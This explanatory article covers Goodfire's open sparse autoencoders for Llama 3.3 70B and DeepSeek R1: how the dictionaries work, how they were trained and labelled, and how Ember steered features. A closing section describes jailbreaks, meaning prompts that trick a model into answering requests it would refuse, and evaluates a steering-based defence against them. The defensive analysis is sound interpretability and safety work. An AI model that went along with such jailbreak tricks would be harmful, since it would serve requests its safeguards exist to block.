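# Goodfire's open sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1

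## What is a sparse autoencoder, and which ones did Goodfire publish?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that converts the internal numbers of a larger one into a short list of active "features". Many of these features match something a person can recognise, such as a programming language or a tone of voice. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, use sparse autoencoders to study language models. In 2025 the San Francisco company Goodfire published sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta, and R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Goodfire also used the Llama autoencoder in Ember, a hosted service that let outside developers find features and turn them up or down. It had withdrawn Ember's public interface by February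 2026.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a vector, a long row of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In Llama 3.3 70B, it holds 8,192 numbers for each token and passes through 80 layers, after which the model converts the last vector into a probability for every possible next token. The values the model computes for a particular text are called activations, and they change with every token, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends.

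Reading activations one number at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. There is even less reason to expect the individual numbers of the residual stream to have their own meanings, because one could scramble the coordinates with a linear transformation, undo the scrambling in the weights that read them, and get a model that behaves identically.

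The usual explanation for why features are mixed together in a network is superposition. The network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, with the directions not all at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed this in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was rare, it stored more than two. These features interfered with each other a little, but they seldom occurred together, so the interference reduced accuracy less than leaving them out would have.

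This picture is less certain for large models. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company's first long account of its method, calls it "still largely an intuition" with limited evidence beyond toy models. Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on/off neuron and four equally likely inputs, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network gets A right and guesses among three options for the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two options, and the loss drops to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.

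### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate the directions that are combined in a model's activations. Researchers run a large body of text through the model, save the activations at one layer, and train the autoencoder to reproduce them. The language model does not change. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose it partly because it takes less compute to process than the model's wider layers, and partly because they expected abstract features to sit near the middle. Goodfire also used the residual stream for its Llama models.

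The copying has two steps. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and produces a vector $h$ with one number per feature:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

The matrix $W_{enc}$ has one row for each feature. The encoder takes the dot product of each row with $x$ and adds that feature's bias, a fixed offset. ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. The vector $h$ is usually several times longer than $x$, and the ratio of the two lengths is the expansion factor.

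The decoder goes back the other way and produces $\hat{x}$, the copy:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,h + b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's direction in activation space. The copy is the sum of these directions, each weighted by its feature's activation in $h$, plus an offset. Researchers also call a trained autoencoder a dictionary because it amounts to a list of these directions.

Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make this loss as small as possible:

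$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \beta \sum_i h_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the total feature activation, known as the L1 penalty, multiplied by a number $\beta$ that the researchers choose. Without the penalty, the autoencoder can copy $x$ very well with hundreds or thousands of features active at once, none of which needs to mean anything. A larger $\beta$ leaves fewer features active but makes the copy less accurate.

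Under this formula, halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty without changing the autoencoder's copy of its input. Templeton and colleagues prevented this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Goodfire gives the unweighted sum in its write-up, but says that it tuned $\beta$ and otherwise took its settings from the recipe Anthropic published in April 2024, which Templeton and colleagues also followed.

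To see how sparse a dictionary is, researchers count the non-zero entries of $h$ on each token and average the counts over $N$ tokens. The result is L0:

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert h(x_n)\rVert_0$$

*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* reports an L0 of 121 for Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B dictionary and 91 for the one for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In Templeton and colleagues' Claude dictionaries, the largest of which had about 34 million features, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. These figures don't measure whether the features make sense to a person, though Goodfire describes it as a common belief that dictionaries with a lower L0 are easier to interpret.

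### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream held only three numbers, the dictionary had five features, and all the offsets were zero. The current token's activation is $x = (3, 4, 2)$.

| Feature | Encoder row | Row times $x$ | After ReLU | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 0) | −1 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 1, 0) | −2 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | (0, 0, 1) |
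| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.8 | 0 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) |

Of the five features, only 3 and 4 are active. The decoder adds 2 × (0, 0, 1) to 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and gets (3, 4, 2), which equals the input, so the reconstruction error is zero. The penalty is 7$\beta$, and the L0 for this token is 2. If the next token activated three features, the average L0 over both tokens would be 2.5.

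Features 1, 2 and 3 could also have rebuilt the vector perfectly, with activations of 3, 4 and 2, but the penalty would have been 9$\beta$. There are infinitely many ways to reach (3, 4, 2), because the five unknown activations have to satisfy only three equations. Bricken and colleagues point out that recovering a long vector from a short one looks impossible for this reason, and that it becomes feasible only if most of the long vector's entries are zero.

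The penalty also distorts the copy slightly. With $\beta$ at 0.1, lowering both active features by 0.05 adds 0.005 to the squared error but takes 0.01 off the penalty, so the loss falls even though the copy is worse. Real dictionaries have much larger errors. Those of Templeton and colleagues left up to 35% of the variance in Claude's activations unexplained.

Training gives each feature a number and a direction but no name, so a language model reads passages that activate the feature and writes a short description, called a label. Steering means raising or lowering a feature while the model being steered generates text. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which raising one feature made Llama describe the Andromeda Galaxy in pirate speech.

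### Chat models, reasoning models and open weights

Goodfire used the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta trained to follow instructions in conversation and which normally starts its answer straight away. DeepSeek trained R1 to write a long chain of thought first, in which it tries an approach, checks it and often backtracks before answering. A sparse autoencoder for R1 can therefore pick up features of this reasoning as well as of the answer, and Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports features for backtracking, among others. Goodfire worked on the full 671-billion-parameter R1. Several much smaller distilled models also carry the R1 name, which DeepSeek made by training existing small models on R1's outputs.

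Both Llama and R1 have open weights, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. A sparse autoencoder needs a model's activations, and a company's chat window returns only text. With the weights, a researcher can run the model, record the activations at any layer, change them, and see what the model writes next. Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outsiders could read about its features but could not rerun the experiments on the model.

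Goodfire acknowledged that R1 is too large for most independent researchers to run, so it also uploaded databases of the text examples that activate each R1 feature most strongly. Researchers can search these databases on an ordinary computer, but they cannot test what a feature does without running the model.

### Goodfire and its releases

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a type of American for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. When it launched Ember, Goodfire described that purpose as understanding AI models to make generative AI safer and more reliable. It now describes itself more broadly, as a research company that uses interpretability to "understand, learn from, and design" AI systems.

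Goodfire offered a hosted product before it released anything to download. In September 2024 it launched a preview website where visitors could chat with Llama 3 8B and adjust its features. In December it launched Ember, which offered two newer Llama models. Goodfire promised to open the sparse autoencoders behind Ember "in the upcoming weeks", and did so on schedule.

| Date | What Goodfire released | Model | Where the dictionary reads |
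|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | Preview website | Llama 3 8B | Layer 19 |
| December 2024 | Ember, a hosted service | Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B | Layers 50 and 19 |
| 10 January 2025 | Two dictionaries to download | Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B | Layers 50 and 19 |
| April 2025 | Two dictionaries to download | DeepSeek R1 | Layer 37 |
| May 2025 | One dictionary to download | SDXL Turbo, an image generator | An early block that sets the composition |
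| June 2025 | One dictionary to download | Evo 2, a model of DNA | Layer 26 |
| August 2025 | One dictionary to download | gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI language model | Layer 15 |

Dates from April 2025 on come from Goodfire's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The page shows when each item last changed, so the first upload may be somewhat older. The possible dates for the R1 upload fall within a narrow range. Goodfire last updated the accompanying dataset of reasoning problems on 15 April, and according to the model card, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, the company first uploaded a faulty version of the "logic" dictionary and replaced it on 17 April. One of the two R1 dictionaries covers general reasoning (evidently the "logic" one), and the other covers mathematics. Goodfire described them as the first public dictionaries for a true reasoning model, and for any model of that size.

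Goodfire's repository *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* contains one 4.3-gigabyte file of weights, a short configuration file and a page of documentation. It doesn't include Llama itself, which anyone who wants to apply the sparse autoencoder to new text must get from Meta.

The later releases applied the same idea to images and DNA. For SDXL Turbo, an image generator, small patches of the image take the place of tokens. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* describes a grid of 256 patches and a dictionary of 10,240 features, eight times the length of the vector for each patch. The app Paint With Ember used the same dictionary to let users paint a concept, such as a boat, onto part of a picture. Another release covers Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, trained on more than nine trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. Goodfire published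 *Interpreting Evo 2* in February 2025, some months before the date on the download.

Goodfire built the SDXL Turbo and Evo 2 dictionaries with a variant called BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations in each batch of data and sets the rest to zero. This replaces the penalty on activity in the loss above, so researchers can choose the average number of active features directly rather than adjusting $\beta$ to reach it. For SDXL Turbo, Goodfire chose an average of ten active features per patch, and busier patches can have more.

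The last dictionary on the list, for gpt-oss-20b, has "Hackathon" in its name. In September 2026 Goodfire's Hugging Face page still showed the same six entries, one of which contains both R1 dictionaries. The page did not include the original Llama 3 8B dictionary, which visitors to the 2024 preview had used through the website.

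## How was the Llama 3.3 70B dictionary trained, and what does it capture?

Goodfire described its training method most fully for Llama 3 8B, the small model behind its 2024 preview website. For the 70B dictionary, McGrath and colleagues write only that the method was "broadly consistent" with that earlier work. Most of what outsiders know about the training therefore comes from the 8B account, and Goodfire may have changed some details for the 70B dictionary.

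### From conversations to activations

Goodfire trained the dictionary on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real conversations between people and language models. According to Goodfire's model card, the company ran these conversations through the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B and collected the activations at layer 50. For its Llama 3.1 8B dictionary, Goodfire used the same conversations and layer 19. The models have 80 and 32 layers respectively, so both dictionaries use residual stream activations from about 60% of the way through.

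In the 8B pipeline, Goodfire collected activations in a buffer, shuffled them once it was full, wrote them to disk, and later loaded them to train the autoencoder. Neighbouring tokens tend to be about the same thing, so without shuffling, one training batch might come mostly from a conversation about tax law and the next from one about cooking. At layer 50 of the 70B model, each token produces 8,192 numbers, so saving the activations for a billion tokens would take about 16 terabytes at two bytes per number. Goodfire has not said how many tokens it used.

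Its model card doesn't give the number of features either. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the dictionary to analyse large collections of text, and they put its width at 65,536. That is eight times the length of the residual stream vector. The released file supports the figure. The encoder and decoder each need one number for every pairing of a feature with a residual stream dimension, and the file stores its numbers in four bytes each:

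$$2 \times 65{,}536 \times 8{,}192 \times 4 \approx 4.29 \text{ billion bytes}$$

The file in Goodfire's repository is 4.3 gigabytes. The offsets add less than a third of a megabyte.

With an L0 of 121, the average feature is active on about one token in 540. The 8B dictionary has an L0 of 91 and, as far as Jiang and colleagues know, the same width, so its average feature would be active on about one token in 720. The largest of Anthropic's Claude dictionaries had roughly 500 times as many features as either.

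### Why Goodfire kept the design simple

For the 8B dictionary, Goodfire used a plain ReLU and an L1 penalty, although newer designs scored better on some measures. One of these, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest activations on each token. Another, JumpReLU, sets an activation to zero unless it passes a threshold learned for each feature. Goodfire was concerned that both seemed to produce some features that are active on a very large share of tokens. Such features are hard to interpret because most tokens have little in common. Investigating the problem properly would have delayed the preview website, so Goodfire chose "simplicity & velocity".

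Both Llama dictionaries seem more likely to use ReLU with an L1 penalty than BatchTopK, the variant that Goodfire later chose for images and DNA. When Goodfire announced the release, it named as its starting point the same Anthropic recipe it had followed for the preview. The L0 figures of 121 and 91 also suggest a penalty, because with BatchTopK Goodfire would probably have chosen a round number, as it did for its image dictionary. Jiang and colleagues believe that both dictionaries use BatchTopK, but they say so only "to the best of our knowledge".

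With an L1 penalty, several features can end up responding to similar inputs. Goodfire saw this often and calls the near-copies "echo" features. One feature with an activation of 1 adds $\beta$ to the loss, and two near-copies with activations of ½ add the same amount, $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta$, so the penalty doesn't push training to merge them. A penalty on the square root of each activation would add about 1.41$\beta$ for the pair and so favour the single feature. Because of echoes, the 65,536 features probably represent fewer distinct concepts than that. Echoes also make it harder to suppress a behaviour, since turning down one copy may leave the others working.

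### Chat data, web text and mixtures

Goodfire tried other training data for the 8B model before settling on LMSYS-Chat-1M. Dictionaries trained on a non-chat model, or on web text from the FineWeb dataset, had interesting features that didn't transfer as well to chat. Goodfire thinks this is because many features that strongly influence the model's behaviour are active on special tokens, which mark where each turn of a chat begins and ends. These include features indicating that the reply should be in a certain style. Ordinary web pages don't contain these tokens, so a dictionary trained on web text can't learn those features.

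Training on a mix of chat data, instruction data and web text produced a wider range of features, but also far more dead features, which never activate, and more that activate very rarely. Many features in the mixed dictionaries were interpretable, but they seemed to Goodfire much less suitable for steering.

From this, Goodfire conjectured that features become readable before they become good to steer with. It suggested that the encoder may train faster than the decoder, or that steering may need a more accurate feature than reading does. If the encoder does train faster, a half-trained feature could have a sensible label but steer poorly. The label describes the text on which the feature activates, which depends on the encoder, while steering pushes the model along the feature's direction, which belongs to the decoder.

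The conjecture would also explain why mixed data did worse. Suppose a concept appears on one chat token in 100,000, so that a billion tokens of chat contain 10,000 examples. If web text that never mentions the concept replaces half of the chat, only 5,000 examples are left to train the feature.

Goodfire gave no measurements to support this. A direct test would be to train on the mixture for longer and see whether steering catches up. Goodfire expected mixtures to do better as it scaled up training, but it trained the 70B dictionary on LMSYS-Chat-1M alone.

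### How much of the model survives the copy?

An autoencoder can have a small reconstruction error and still lose something the model needs, because a small error in an important direction can do more harm than a large one elsewhere. Goodfire therefore also measured what it calls fidelity. It put the dictionary's copy in place of the real activations, let the model carry on through its remaining layers, and checked how much worse its predictions became. The quality of a prediction here is its log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With the symbols renamed, Goodfire's formula is:

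$$F = \frac{\ell_{\text{copy}} - \ell_{\text{real}}}{\ell_{\text{zeros}} - \ell_{\text{real}}}$$

Here $F$ is the fidelity, $\ell_{\text{real}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $\ell_{\text{copy}}$ is the loss with the copy in place, and $\ell_{\text{zeros}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the copy.

Goodfire describes fidelity as the degree to which the dictionary captures what matters to the model, so one would expect a high score to be good. The printed formula runs the other way. A perfect copy scores 0, and a copy no better than zeros scores 1. Researchers more often report "loss recovered", which *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), a paper on another kind of sparse autoencoder, defines like this:

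$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\ell_{\text{zeros}} - \ell_{\text{copy}}}{\ell_{\text{zeros}} - \ell_{\text{real}}}$$

The two scores always add up to 1, so Goodfire's formula gives the share of the loss that the dictionary fails to recover. The losses in this example are invented:

| What the later layers receive | Log-loss | Typical probability of the right token | Fidelity as printed | Loss recovered |
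|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real activations | 1.5 | 22% | 0 | 1 |
| The dictionary's copy | 1.9 | 15% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Zeros | 9.5 | less than 0.01% | 1 | 0 |

In this example, the model has become about a third less likely to pick the right token, even though the loss recovered is 0.95. The score is high because replacing the activations with zeros damages a model so badly that almost any reasonable copy looks good by comparison.

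Goodfire published no reconstruction figure for the 70B dictionary. It wrote in the release announcement that it had evaluated both Llama dictionaries on "typical sparsity and fidelity metrics" and on steering, but it reported only the L0. The model card and the write-up by McGrath and colleagues don't give a reconstruction figure either. The L0 of 121 is therefore hard to judge, since sparsity comes at the expense of reconstruction accuracy. A researcher with enough hardware to run Llama 3.3 70B could measure the fidelity from the released weights.

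### Labelling the features

A dictionary of 65,536 features is too large to label by hand. In its 8B work, Goodfire collected passages for each feature that was still active after training, each containing the token that activated the feature and the text before it, and asked Anthropic's Claude what the passages had in common. Goodfire included weak activations as well as strong ones because the strongest alone can suggest too narrow a label. For example, a feature might respond strongly to Paris and weakly to any capital city, and a labeller who saw only the strongest passages would call it "Paris".

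To score a label, Goodfire gave a language model the label, a passage that activated the feature and one that didn't, and counted how often the model could tell the passages apart. Guessing would be right half the time. Labels for features with several unrelated meanings tend to score a little worse, because a short label will miss some of the meanings.

Unrelated features are easy to tell apart, so Goodfire also tested whether its labels could distinguish similar ones. For each feature, it found ten of the labels closest in meaning to the feature's own. It then gave a language model the original label and four passages, one from the correct feature and three from features with similar labels, and asked it to pick the passage that matched. Goodfire repeated this ten times per feature. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time, and Goodfire concluded that its labels could separate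 even similar features. It reported this result for the 8B preview dictionary and published no equivalent for the 70B one.

In both tests, the model is told that one of the passages is right, so a label can pass even if the feature misses most of the text that fits its description. Jiang and colleagues checked both of the later Llama dictionaries for this problem, using three collections of 1,000 documents each: general text from the Pile dataset, abstracts in quantitative biology, and GPT-5's answers to chat prompts. For 100 features, they asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which documents had the property that the label described, and compared its answers with the documents on which the feature was active.

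They summarised the match as an F1 score, which is high only if the feature is active on most of the right documents and few wrong ones. Suppose a feature is active on 200 documents, Gemini picks out 150, and 120 are on both lists. Then 60% of the feature's documents are right, and the feature covers 80% of Gemini's, for an F1 of 0.69.

With Goodfire's original labels, the 70B dictionary's scores had a similar spread on all three collections. The 8B dictionary's scores were about as stable across collections but varied more between features. This stability is better than one might expect from dictionaries trained only on chat. When Jiang and colleagues wrote new labels for each collection, the 70B dictionary did significantly better than the 8B one on GPT-5's answers and about the same on the other two collections. But they sampled only features that were active in more than a tenth of the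 documents, so the test doesn't cover the rare, specific features that a specialist might care about most.

Researchers who use the labels tend to be wary of them. Jiang and colleagues relabelled the 200 most relevant features before comparing the outputs of different models. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) call Goodfire's labels unreliable for many features, but they cite earlier research on automatic labelling in general and did not measure the labels in this dictionary. Jiang and colleagues also found labels for only 61,521 features, about 4,000 short of the dictionary's full width, and suggest that Goodfire's removal of harmful features may explain the gap.

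The labels are weakest for features that are active on special tokens and punctuation, which according to Goodfire include many of the most influential features. For example, a feature might be active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn whenever the user has asked for a poem. Every passage the labeller sees ends in that marker, so Claude is likely to describe the marker and overlook the request. Goodfire suggested instead labelling features by how the output changes when they are raised or removed. It also reported that letting the labeller revise its answers helped substantially in early experiments.

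Neuronpedia, a site that hosts browsable pages for the features of many models, announced in its November 2025 *fall update* that it had added the 70B dictionary with a second set of labels. On Neuronpedia, feature 65,430 carries the label "tutorials and examples", written by a small Gemini model, and is active on about one token in 700. The site also lists the ten tokens that the feature makes most likely. Nine are forms of "example" or "sample", and "tutorial" ranks tenth, although it comes first in the label. The nine include the Russian and Chinese words for "example", which suggests that the feature represents the idea and not just an English word.

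### The feature map

McGrath and colleagues published an interactive map of the 70B dictionary, with one point for each available feature. They made it with UMAP, an algorithm that plots long vectors in two dimensions and tends to place similar ones close together. Neighbouring points usually have something in common, but the distance between far-apart groups doesn't mean much.

The map has clusters for cognitive biases, biomedical knowledge, physics and programming. One cluster covers several ways of handling names, including placeholders, citations and name prefixes. McGrath and colleagues were surprised by this range because the dictionary was trained only on internet chat. They also found many features that seem to make fine distinctions between types of behaviour, but had not checked whether those features affect the model differently.

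Another large cluster covers the sounds and letters of words. McGrath and colleagues wondered whether these features are affected by a problem called absorption, but left the question open. A dictionary might contain one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". Because the L1 penalty favors activating one feature over two, the "snake" feature can come to encode the first letter as well, and the "starts with S" feature then does not activate on that word. Someone who relied on the "starts with S" label would not know about such exceptions.

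Features for special tokens and for text that recurs in every chat, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date, mostly sit away from the main body of the map, alone or in small groups. McGrath and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. The first is that activations on special tokens are often very large, which may make the matching features large too and so place them far from the rest. The second is that the model and the dictionary may have memorised text they saw so many times and stored it differently from everything else.

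### The limits Goodfire stated

The dictionary covers only one layer. In its 8B work, Goodfire noticed that some features steered the model reliably while similar-looking ones had little or no effect. It suspected that a model can spread a concept over several layers, so a single-layer dictionary captures only part of the concept. The choice of layer may also matter. McKenzie and colleagues got better steering by applying the layer 50 directions at layer 33, and they attribute this mismatch between layers to the lack of other dictionaries for models of this size.

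McGrath and colleagues also concede that the dictionary captures "only a fraction" of what the model computes. They attribute this partly to limited training data and partly to a general limitation of sparse autoencoders, none of which had completely reconstructed a model's activations. Some of what is missing may not take the form of directions, in which case no list of directions could capture it. The cause was unknown when they wrote, though they cite early evidence that scale alone would not close the gap.

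The last limit is that steering and detection seem to need different kinds of dictionary. In Goodfire's experience, steering works best with a narrow, sparse dictionary near the middle of the model. Detecting whether a text has some property probably needs a wider dictionary, at an early or late layer depending on the task. The 70B dictionary has 65,536 features at layer 50, which is closer to what suits steering, although Goodfire promoted it for both purposes. McGrath and colleagues thought that combining two newer methods might resolve the conflict. Crosscoders learn features across all layers at once, and Matryoshka autoencoders nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The dictionaries Goodfire has released since then still read one layer each.

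## How did Goodfire's hosted service steer a model with features?

Ember ran Llama on Goodfire's servers and changed chosen features while the model generated text. A developer sent an ordinary chat request with a list of feature edits. Goodfire called a model plus such a list a "variant". The edits did not change the model's parameters, so a developer could save a variant as a short text file, reload it later or clear it. Goodfire explained the calculation behind these edits most fully for the Llama 3 8B preview.

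### Changing one feature

The simplest way to steer would be to encode an activation, change one feature, and give the decoder's copy to the next layer. But the copy is imperfect, so this would damage the model even if nobody changed a feature. Goodfire therefore kept track of the error. It wrote each activation as

$$x = f_{dec}(h) + \epsilon$$

where $f_{dec}(h)$ is the decoder's copy and $\epsilon$ is everything the copy missed. To steer, Goodfire replaced $h$ with an edited list $\tilde{h}$, decoded that, and added the same error back:

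$$\tilde{x} = f_{dec}(\tilde{h}) + \epsilon$$

The model then carried on from $\tilde{x}$ through its remaining layers to its next prediction.

Because the decoder only adds up weighted directions, the two equations simplify when a single feature $i$ changes. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\tilde{x} = x + (\tilde{h}_i - h_i)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. Take the five-feature dictionary from the earlier worked example, with $x = (3, 4, 2)$, and suppose the penalty has lowered its two active features to 1.95 and 4.95. The copy is (2.97, 3.96, 1.95) and the error is (0.03, 0.04, 0.05). Raising feature 4 by 3 turns the copy into (4.77, 6.36, 1.95), and adding the error gives (4.8, 6.4, 2). That is the original activation plus 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0). A dictionary with a large reconstruction error can therefore still steer well, provided the feature's direction is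 right.

Some features normally reach much higher activations than others, so Goodfire put them on a common scale. In the preview, the strongest edits set a feature to $h_{max}$, its highest activation in the passages used for labelling, or to $-h_{max}$. A ReLU encoder never produces a negative activation, but Goodfire allowed negative edits because they can block a feature. For Ember, Goodfire gave −1 to 1 as the typical range of steering strengths. Its software stored each feature's maximum activation with the edit, so a strength of 0.5 probably meant half of that maximum.

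Developers could also choose between pinning, which held a feature at a fixed value, and nudging, the default, which pushed it up or down from its current value. Goodfire's *Advanced Functionality*, a tutorial for the Llama 3 8B version, describes nudging as amplifying a feature where it is already present. Goodfire's code adds the value instead, and the tutorial's example fits addition better. With a pirate feature nudged by 0.6, the model answered "Hello. How are you?" with "Ahoy matey!" The prompt has nothing to do with pirates, so the feature's activation was presumably zero, and multiplying it would have had no effect.

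### Finding a feature to change

The preview website suggested features by gradient attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a token the model had just chosen. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. With the symbols renamed, Goodfire's measure was

$$A = z_t - \bar{z}$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of the chosen token and $\bar{z}$ is the mean of all the logits. Goodfire computed how fast $A$ would change with each feature at each token position, added up the results over the positions, and showed the user the features with the highest totals. Taking the maximum over positions instead was much less reliable.

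Subtracting the mean removes features that raise every logit equally, since these leave the probabilities unchanged. Using the log-probability of the chosen token would also remove them, but it would give a positive score to features that only lower a rival token's logit. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 50% and "London" 40%. A feature that lowers London's logit by 1 for each unit of activation scores 0.4 on the log-probability of "Paris". It scores almost nothing on $A$, because one logit hardly changes the mean over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Goodfire had found it confusing to see such features in the same list as features that raise the chosen token's logit.

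Attribution is also limited because a gradient predicts the effect of a small change, while steering may move a feature all the way to its maximum. A feature with a high total is worth trying, but the user still has to steer with it to see what it does.

Goodfire's *Quickstart* for Ember lists three other ways to find features. One was to search the labels for a phrase such as "formal writing style", which works only if the labels are right.

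Another method was contrastive search, where the developer supplied two sets of conversations that differed in the property of interest. In an example from Goodfire's *Accessing Features*, both sets contain the question "Hi how are you?", but the reply is ordinary in one and in pirate speech in the other. Ember returned the features that would steer towards each set, and the developer could reorder them by relevance to a description. This method starts from the model's activations, so a bad label matters less, but it can pick up accidental differences. If the pirate replies are also longer, some of the features may be about length.

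The third was Auto Steer, which needed only a short request such as "be funny". According to *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an independent test of the tool, Auto Steer first generated examples with and without the requested behaviour. It then used the dictionary to find features that separated the two sets, optimised a strength for each, and returned a short list of features and strengths.

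Edits could also depend on other features. In one of Goodfire's examples, Llama 3 8B switched to pirate speech only if the activation of a whale feature rose above 0.1, so it answered a question about whales as a pirate but answered one about squids normally. A developer could also set Ember to stop generating when a feature, such as one for inappropriate content, became too active.

### The pirate test

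McGrath and colleagues showed how steering strength affects a model's answers. They raised one pirate-speech feature in Llama 3.3 70B, asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy, and had Claude rate each answer from 0 to 100 on how coherent and pirate-like it was.

At a strength of 0.4, some pirate speech appeared. Around 0.5, the style changed completely and the rating rose sharply. At 0.6, most of the facts were still right, apart from the galaxy's size. At 1, many facts were wrong. The model also gave quantities in nautical units such as knots, and its numbers were of much more ordinary size. At 1.4, every factual claim was false, but Claude still gave the answer a high score.

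Claude rated responses for coherence and style, so a fluent response in pirate style could score well on both even if all its facts were wrong. McGrath and colleagues suggest having the judge check facts too, perhaps as a separate score, but they warn that such ratings may have other undiscovered problems. They don't know why steering damages factual recall. One possibility is that the edit pushes along the pirate direction at every token, including those where the model is retrieving a distance or a date, and disturbs information it needs there.

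This example used only one feature and one question, so the useful range of about 0.5 to 0.6 may not hold for other features. Goodfire later found that steering R1 at all "required some novel insights".

### Auto Steer against a plain instruction

*Mind the Coherence Gap* compared Auto Steer with simply asking the model for the desired behaviour. It tested both methods on Ember's two Llama models, using 10 goals, such as "be professional", and 30 prompts for each goal. GPT-4o-mini rated every answer from 1 to 5 for coherence and for the requested behaviour, with 3 on the behaviour scale meaning no change.

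Adding the request to the end of the prompt generally produced at least as much of the behaviour as Auto Steer, without making the answers less coherent. Auto Steer alone lowered coherence by about 0.6 points. Combining the two gave the strongest behaviour, with a gain of about 0.4 points, but the answers were still less coherent. In one failure, a model steered to be more creative got stuck repeating words like "ideas" and "creative".

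On the 70B model, a more manual method did better than Auto Steer on both scores. It found ten features by searching the labels, then prompted Llama 3.3 70B to choose three and set their strengths. So at least some of Auto Steer's weakness came from how it chose features and set their strengths, rather than the dictionary.

The study was a week-long project with arbitrarily chosen goals, and its author asks readers to treat the numbers as directional. The experiments date from January 2025, before Goodfire updated its software. The judge didn't check facts, so the ratings could have missed the kind of damage that McGrath and colleagues saw.

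### Jailbreaks and financial news

When Goodfire launched Ember, it gave two demonstrations of more practical uses. One was a defence against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. When Ember detected a pattern of features associated with jailbreaks, it raised the model's refusal feature. Goodfire tested this on prompts from the StrongREJECT dataset and wrote that it could "drastically increase" robustness "without affecting performance, latency or cost".

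Goodfire gave no figures for this in the announcement, and its *Jailbreak Resistance* page only repeats that the effect was drastic. To judge the defence, a reader would need to know how often jailbreaks worked before and after, how often the steered model refused harmless requests, and how well it performed on ordinary tasks. Goodfire also didn't compare it with a simpler defence, such as a warning in the system prompt or a separate filter.

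The claim about performance is the most doubtful part. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that raising refusal features made a model harder to jailbreak but worse at general benchmarks, even on safe inputs. Goodfire's defence should hurt performance less because it steers only after detecting a jailbreak, but how much less depends on how often it mistakes safe inputs for jailbreaks.

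Choosing the features more carefully may also help. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compares the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak wrapped around them, and selects features whose activations on the words of the request change significantly. This selection improved safety and reduced the model's loss of usefulness.

In the other demonstration, Goodfire sorted financial news with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests. The tree used three features of Llama 3.1 8B, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", and was right 75% of the time. Goodfire suggested that such classifiers might be faster and cheaper than prompting a model with examples or fine-tuning one, but it didn't report the accuracy of either alternative, of a simple word-count classifier, or of a classifier trained on the model's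 raw activations.

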